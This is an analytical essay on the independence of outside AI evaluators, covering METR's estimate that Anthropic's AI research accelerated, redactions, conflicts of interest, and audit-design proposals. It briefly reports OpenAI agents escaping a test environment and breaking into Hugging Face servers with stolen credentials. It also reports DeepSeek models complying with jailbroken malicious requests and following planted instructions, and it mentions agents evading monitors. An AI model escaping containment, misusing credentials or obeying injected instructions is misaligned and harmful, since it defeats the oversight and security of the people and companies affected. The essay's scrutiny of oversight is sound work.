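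METR published its conclusion on 5 November. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applied to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. The team said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
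|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The benchmark index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single number to compare models over several years. A speed of 1.9 means the company made nearly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's group had criticised Rasmussen's reactor study for leaving this kind of uncertainty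 out of its error range. METR reported it, although many readers will have seen only the headline figure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, opened its online summary with "around twice as quickly".

METR's access to unreleased models affected the benchmark result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, when Anthropic announced Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models' scores made a lasting change look more likely.

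Other evidence suggests a smaller change. Anthropic may have had a relatively slow period before October 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it was. That could explain why the figure for all developers is lower, at 1.4. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The two explanations have quite different implications, and the index alone is not enough to distinguish between them.

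According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That makes the team's conclusion somewhat more persuasive, just as Muller's temperature record was more persuasive because it came from a sceptic.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up simply by increasing its training compute faster than before. It thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. If progress is twice as fast, AI alone would have raised the speed to 1.8 times the old rate with an 80% share of the increase, or 1.5 times with a 50% share.

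Anthropic's staff did not agree on the answer either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role.

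In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, employees said the best internal model made them on average about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this may be compatible with the company progressing only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Her argument starts from the fact that models improve through both larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each contributed half of the old rate of progress. If training runs keep growing as before, they still contribute 0.5, so algorithms must contribute 1.5 for the total to reach 2. Progress in algorithms would then be three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, and computing power grows no faster than before, then tripling progress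 in algorithms requires

3² = 9

times as much labour. Cotra allows for an increase in algorithmic progress of two to three times, which gives a range of 4 to 9 for labour. She then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The match with the poll only weakly supports either number, because METR treated the poll as very loose evidence and different assumptions about the value of computing power would change Cotra's result a good deal. The calculation still helps explain why someone can feel far more productive in a company whose models are improving only twice as fast. An experiment that takes an afternoon to prepare may still have to wait for a training run.

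### The missing evidence

Readers can't independently determine how much of the acceleration came from AI, because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Cotra, this included METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz notes that METR also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown whether the acceleration was likely to continue. He suggested that Congress obtain the full report.

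Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but defended the redactions, arguing that the details could help competitors go faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing.

METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Such evidence benefits most from a second reader. Because it was redacted, the public has to trust METR's interpretation. Had the redacted material been a table of unambiguous measurements, the public would only have to trust that METR had copied the numbers correctly. METR said that readers were relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

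### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could still reveal one important difference between what Anthropic knew and what it had told the public. In the public version of the August report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version as less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

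METR worked out from the private figures that a leading indicator used by Anthropic pointed to a speed of 1.97 times the old rate. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

The public sentence was defensible as a summary of Anthropic's best guess. However, a reader would naturally have taken it to mean that the company was fairly sure the figure was below 2, and might have imagined something like 1.3. An estimate just under 2 does little to rule out a higher figure. METR's later benchmark result, for example, was 1.9 with an upper limit of 2.8, which leaves about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2 if the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

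The number matters because Anthropic's policy uses it. As Cotra summarises the version in force since July, the company reaches a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress" when it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

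This definition does not require proof and covers expected as well as observed progress, so METR's figures would be enough for many readers. Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, is more cautious. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold at the time.

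METR gave its verdict on the July models sixteen weeks after 15 July. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the earlier rate, it made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months. A careful review of AI acceleration can therefore be out of date when it is published, and the problem gets worse as the acceleration continues.

### What changed at Anthropic

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

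Anthropic had already been moving in this direction, so the timing of its announcement does not show that METR prompted it. According to Mowshowitz, the company had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 in its September safety document for Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in the equivalent document for its Haiku model. In the same week as METR's report, an earlier version of the securities filing said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company had its own data and might have made the same announcement in November without METR.

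METR may still have influenced the decision. Its staff had been asking Anthropic's researchers about this subject since August, and the company would have found it awkward to keep saying "not yet" after METR published the figure of 1.97. By pointing to future models, Anthropic could declare the threshold met without accepting METR's suggestion that the July models might have crossed it. Only dated internal drafts or a statement from the decision-makers could show how much the review contributed.

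The smaller changes are easier to trace. After METR questioned Anthropic's account of how it had trained Opus 4, Anthropic corrected it. Anthropic also revised both sabotage reports, and METR expected it to correct the survey result. These changes made the reports more accurate. But METR did not report in any of these cases that Anthropic had delayed or withdrawn a model because of a review, and the public was already using Opus 4.6 when METR finished its reviews of that model.

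### What OpenAI accepted and refused

OpenAI gave a fuller account of its response to reviewers in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and alter. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang had examined OpenAI's attempt to retrain the model for dangerous uses. OpenAI reported in its gpt-oss documentation that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. METR published its own summary of the exchange that October.

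Some of the accepted recommendations changed the experiment. OpenAI added training data about troubleshooting laboratory procedures and a new test of this skill, with questions the model could not have seen. It also replaced an outdated virology test and stated more clearly how much money and skill it assumed an attacker would have.

OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. The reviewers wanted it to let the model attempt each problem many times in every test and keep the best attempt. OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected it to make little difference in the rest. The reviewers also wanted OpenAI to drop an older test of laboratory procedures because about a third of the questions might have had wrong answers. OpenAI removed those questions but kept the others so that people could compare results with earlier models. The reviewers also worried that some of the models OpenAI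 used for comparison would refuse dangerous questions and so score below their actual ability. OpenAI replied that its earlier experiments had found only minor differences.

OpenAI's reasons are plausible, though they depend partly on experiments that outsiders could not inspect. The list still shows readers which doubts remained, so someone who thinks repeated attempts would have made the model much more dangerous can tell which of OpenAI's decisions to question. The review also came before the release, which mattered more than usual because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

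### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

METR needed Anthropic's permission to see most of the evidence it used, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could test models from DeepSeek without permission because the Chinese company publishes them for anyone to download. In September 2025 the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks.

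The centre found that the best American models were ahead on almost every test of ability, with the largest leads in programming and cybersecurity. The differences in security were larger. When the centre used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

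Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes the centre, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, a developer who retrains open models, called the evaluation a political attack presented as science and objected that it contained no evidence of spyware or hidden back doors.

Considerable evidence supports the charge that the evaluation served national rivalry. In its AI plan, published that July, the Trump administration had told the centre to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. The centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading official Chinese claims four times as often as American models did. That is useful to someone choosing a model, but a test built around Chinese propaganda is unlikely to reflect badly on American models. Like Team B, the centre was given a brief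 that favoured one kind of finding.

The American agency predictably ranked American models first, so the ranking is weak evidence. The measurements are more informative. The agency could have chosen tests that made DeepSeek look bad, but a gap between 94% and 8% is too large to blame on a slightly unfair comparison. The gap shows that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, which could be true of a model from any country. That is a narrower conclusion than Lutnick's, and it does not mean that foreign models are dangerous in general. Anyone who doubts DeepSeek's result can download the model and try to get around its safeguards, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat the analysis behind the 80% estimate.

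## How independent are AI reviewers, and what would make them more so?

Readers who cannot repeat an analysis have to ask whether the people who did it had reasons to favor one conclusion. Some critics think AI reviewers are too close to the companies to judge them harshly, while others think they belong to a movement that expects AI to be catastrophic and so tends to find danger. Most of the criticism concerns METR, which has disclosed many of the facts its critics use.

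Gyges made the first case in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive named METR as an example of an outside evaluator and compared the role to a bank supervisor's. Gyges argued that METR had close personal ties to Anthropic, depended on it financially, employed too few people to watch it, and would work there only as long as Anthropic allowed. Much of this is true, but some of the ties are much more likely than others to affect a finding.

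### Selection and access

Anthropic chose METR, and OpenAI chose its four assessors. A company with this power can get a lenient review without finding a dishonest reviewer. Imagine five honest organisations whose estimates of a risk are right on average but typically miss by a factor of three in either direction. If the company can tell from their past work which one will give the lowest estimate, and hires that one, the estimate it receives will typically be too low by a factor of

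3^1.16 ≈ 3.6

The exponent is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the lowest of five random draws and the true value.

Anthropic does not seem to have avoided reviewers who criticize it. By October 2026, when it gave METR more access than any other evaluator, METR had already published objections to two of Anthropic's sabotage reports and to its employee survey. But METR had accepted the company's conclusion each time. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would invite back a reviewer who had called the risk high.

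In notes to its assessment of four companies, METR described how the need to be invited back affects its work. It wrote that it relies on strong working relationships with AI companies, and that this influenced the project's design and smaller decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

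Leaving out claims one can't defend is normal good practice, and METR stands by its conclusions. But someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be, and a reviewer who wants to stay on good terms with a company may unknowingly demand stronger evidence for criticism than for praise.

Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's October review of misalignment risk, which METR had agreed to do before the newer terms. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic removed nothing, and that its comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. That is reassuring about the editing, but it does not show whether Anthropic's veto power affected what they wrote in the first place.

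### Free tokens and shared funders

METR runs on donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text by which companies measure and sell use of their models). Gyges values these tokens in the millions of dollars and considers them a form of payment. METR confirms that it receives them but does not say how much they are worth.

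How much the free tokens affect METR's independence depends partly on how it uses them. A reviewer has to run a model to test it, so free tokens for testing are like an auditor's free access to the accounts. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, which saves it money. Several competing companies supply the tokens, which limits any one company's influence over METR. METR could remove most of the remaining doubt by paying for the tokens it uses for anything other than tests, or by publishing how much it receives from each company.

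Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it evaluates to pay a market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, rules out other grants and investments from those organisations, and bars staff from evaluations in which they have a financial interest. These rules stop a company from paying for a particular answer, but a paid evaluator may still hope for another contract.

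The argument about shared funders is more complicated. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. According to Gyges, the foundation funded the organisation that METR split off from, and later funded a programme at the research organisation RAND that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits this is impossible to prove. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the foundation, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, as he has publicly disclosed.

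The commentator Kevin Bass (2026) made a much stronger claim on the social network X, that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". He reasoned that the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor, held more than $7 billion of the company's stock and was the main funder of a network that includes METR. This does not fit METR's published list of supporters, which includes the Audacious Project, the Pew and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. The list is incomplete, and the RAND grant shows that money can arrive indirectly, but METR does not appear to depend on one person's fortune.

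Even the documented link gives METR only a weak reason to be lenient. Its staff would have to expect a harsh report to lower Anthropic's value, shrink a foundation's wealth, cut a programme at RAND and so cost METR a grant. Shared funders matter more because they tend to support people who think alike. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that one METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce, so two of OpenAI's four assessors have a person in common. The head of another evaluation group, Guidelight, co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute and used to run AI grants at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Four assessors with overlapping backgrounds may share an error that averaging their views would not remove.

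### Friends, offices and job offers

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's investigation of a security incident at OpenAI raised a similar concern. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at the companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

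A possible job at the company being evaluated is a more direct conflict than friendships or distant funders, because the evaluator personally stands to gain. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined AEF-1, a standard for independence written by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations in the field. Evaluators use its checklist to state whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. METR could correctly answer "no" for its November assessment of Anthropic, even though one person on the assessment was in talks with the company about a job. The checklist also did not reveal that another METR researcher had recently left OpenAI and then worked on a report that covered it.

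Other fields define conflicts of interest more broadly. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. American heart associations count ties to a company whose product competes with the one under discussion, and let people with such ties join the discussion but not vote. A rule like this could matter for Goodfire, which assesses OpenAI but received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, but would not bar it from the work on that ground alone.

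Bak-Coleman's examples show gaps in the rules, but none shows that a conflict changed a finding. Some gaps would be easy to close. For example, METR could have taken one person off a team during the job talks. Excluding everyone who had worked at an AI company in the past four years would have a much bigger downside, because it would remove many of the people who understand how these companies train and monitor their models.

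AI companies and evaluators have set some of their own limits on conflicts of interest. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, would also rule out ownership stakes in the company, other significant business with it, and rewards that depend on the findings. These rules address financial conflicts more effectively than friendship, ambition or the wish to be invited back.

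Gyges's complaint about staff numbers is partly right. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges thought only a tiny fraction of the 35 worked directly on evaluating models. That seems too low, since METR's website names 25 technical staff and six people soon moved into Anthropic's offices. But six people can't observe everything that thousands do, so they have to rely on records and on employees who tell them where to look.

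Gyges also accuses METR of complicity for not correcting Anthropic's comparison with bank supervisors. METR had said earlier that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That statement doesn't answer Anthropic's later comparison, but it shows that METR had not been presenting itself as a regulator.

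### Are the reviewers inclined to alarm?

Bass's argument about alarm deserves more attention than the remark about payroll. In this account, the people who fund evaluators also fund journalism about the dangers of AI. As Anthropic grows, its investors have more to give, so warnings about AI grow louder whether or not the danger has increased. Those warnings create demand for evaluators, so an evaluator that found little to worry about would undermine the reason for its own existence.

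METR starts out expecting danger. It says in its mission statement that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and that the world needs early warnings. People who believe this are more likely to apply for jobs there, and donors who believe it are more likely to give. Team B's organisers deliberately chose people with a sombre view, but an evaluation group can end up with similar members without anyone planning it.

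Bass's two charges suggest different biases. If METR needed Anthropic's shares to rise, it would want to reassure investors about Anthropic's models, even while it warned about AI in general. Someone could cite METR's record as evidence of either leniency or alarmism. It accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low in all four of its reviews of sabotage and automated research, but nearly all its main objections were reasons for greater caution.

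Neither pattern is good evidence of bias. A reviewer who checks a safety argument will mostly find gaps in it, and current models may really pose a low risk. METR's response to evidence against its own expectations would be more informative. METR became slightly less worried after Anthropic's correction about Opus 4.6 and hidden tasks, but one small case is weak evidence. No organisation of sceptics with similar access has reviewed the same evidence.

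### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A reviewer also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, which published its report in late August.

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In its first statement, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026).

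The three denied this in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan 2026, Associated Press) gives both accounts. Korbak said he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR *was* his job. The letter said Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

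OpenAI answered the next day that its investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and both may be partly true, since someone can break a rule about confidential information while giving an investigator something useful. Neither side has published the details needed to judge whether the rule was reasonable and whether OpenAI applied it fairly.

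The firing's effect on other employees may not depend on who was right. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote in their letter that communications about the firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". An engineer who notices a fault in a monitoring system now has to consider whether telling an assessor could get them fired. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research reduces this uncertainty only for the employees on OpenAI's approved list.

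### What changed the auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make reviewers more independent comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain polluting plants there had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants.

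The researchers and the regulator picked about half of the plants at random for a new system that changed three things at once. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

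Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting emissions about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

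Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. This matters for the argument about METR, much of which concerns the character and friendships of its staff, because even reviewers of good character may respond to the terms they work under.

The experiment has two limits as a model for AI. The researchers introduced the changes together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Also, a second engineer can measure a smokestack's pollution, but a second reviewer of catastrophic AI risk can only offer another judgment.

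### Applying the lessons to AI

Each of the following proposals would correct some of the possible biases and leave others alone.

| Proposal | What it would correct | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of assurance | Readers' trust in shallow reviews, and reviewers' reliance on the company's word | Deep access, security and many more staff |
| Pooled funding | Fees, free tokens and hopes of another contract | Power for whoever controls the fund |
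| Assignment by a third party | The company's choice of a congenial reviewer | A law or binding contract, and a larger pool of reviewers |
| Two panels with opposed expectations | A shared expectation of danger or safety | Twice the access and staff time |
| Forecasts recorded in advance and scored | A steady lean in either direction | Years of records on many small questions |

Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Labeling each review with its level would help readers of METR's work, who could easily assume that its eleven-week assessment of automated research and its much lighter review of misalignment were equally thorough.

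A level describes how much an auditor could verify, so an audit can reach a high level even if the auditor favors the company. Brundage and colleagues treat auditors' independence separately and discuss alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. High levels would also be expensive and might take engineers away from safety work. A company could come to value the label more than the findings, particularly if it could choose an auditor known for awarding high levels easily.

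Under pooled funding, every large AI company would pay a compulsory levy into a common fund like Gujarat's, and an independent body would use it to pay the reviewers and cover their token costs. Employing 200 reviewers at $400,000 each would cost $80 million a year. The industry could afford this, since Anthropic and Accenture alone expect to put a combined $400 million or more a year into their evaluation work.

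METR avoids company fees by relying on donors, but many of those donors share its concern about AI. A levy would reduce reliance on donors as well as on company fees. However, it would also give power to the people who run the fund, and a government could use the fund to reward the findings it wanted. The US administration told its AI testing centre to examine Chinese models for propaganda, which is a reason to give such a fund some independence from ministers.

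If a third party assigned the reviewers, the company could no longer pick the most lenient one. If the third party chose at random among the five honest organisations described earlier, the estimate would be right on average instead of 3.6 times too low. But if all five shared an assumption that made their estimates twice as high as they should be, choosing at random would not correct that error.

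Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke, but few organisations can evaluate a leading AI model, and some of those would have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest. Companies would also have to give secrets to reviewers they had not chosen, and would probably accept this only under a law or a binding contract. The European Commission's power to appoint experts is the nearest existing example. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review one another's models. Those reviewers would be expert and not friendly with the company under review, but a rival would have its own reasons to find fault and could learn something useful from the secrets.

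Gujarat's repeat measurements would be harder to copy. If engineers repeat one reading in five, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has a chance of

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

of escaping every check. That threat works because auditors take many readings. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in thirteen months, so rechecking one in five would mean rechecking one. It would be more practical for a second team to repeat particular tests within each review. A Hugging Face executive, quoted by EconoTimes, made a related point, that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. But no second team can measure again how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. It can only look at the same evidence and make its own estimate.

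For questions like that, two opposed panels would be more useful, one of people who think the danger is serious and one of qualified people who think it is exaggerated. The Forum's letter goes partway by asking companies to embed several evaluators with differing viewpoints and let them report where they disagree. Two panels would take about twice as much of the company's staff time and double the number of outsiders who know its secrets.

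The verdicts of such panels may tell a reader very little. Suppose the president in the Team B example, who starts with a 30% belief that the threat is worse than the official estimate, appoints both the hawks and the panel that shares the official view. If they judge independently, the hawks will probably sound the alarm while the others reassure him. Multiplying the hawks' chance of an alarm by the other panel's chance of reassurance gives

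0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 if the threat is worse

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 if it is not

The two are identical, so the president should still think the chance is 30%. He would learn from the verdicts only if one of the panels surprised him.

The benefit would have to come from the arguments. A sceptical panel could have examined the evidence that Anthropic made METR remove and, without publishing any secrets, said whether it supported an estimate of 80%. The public would have learned whether people who expected a different answer found METR's reasoning sound. The panels would need equal access and permission to agree with each other. Otherwise, each would just be arguing for one side.

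Forecasts made in advance could show over time whether a reviewer leans one way. Before a company starts using a model, the reviewer, the company and a sceptical group could each record probabilities for events that can be checked within a year. They might forecast whether a red team will get past the monitoring system, or whether the company will find an agent that evaded its monitors for a week. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about what its model could do within three months, and their answers could have served as forecasts if they had included proper probabilities.

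The reviewers would need to make many forecasts before their record could show whether they were too pessimistic. If a reviewer gives each of five independent events a 30% chance, and those estimates are correct, there is still about a 17% chance that none of the events will happen. Seeing none happen would therefore not show that the reviewer was too pessimistic. With 50 such events, the reviewer should expect about 15 to happen. If the estimates were correct, the chance of five or fewer happening would be below one in a thousand, so that result would be strong evidence of pessimism. In practice, many of the events would depend on the same model or monitoring system, so it would take more than 50 forecasts to get evidence that strong.

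Scoring would also give reviewers some protection from the companies, because reviewers with good records could point to them after an unwelcome finding. But someone who predicts monitoring failures well can still be wrong about whether such failures could lead to a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between its participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views about long-term risk.
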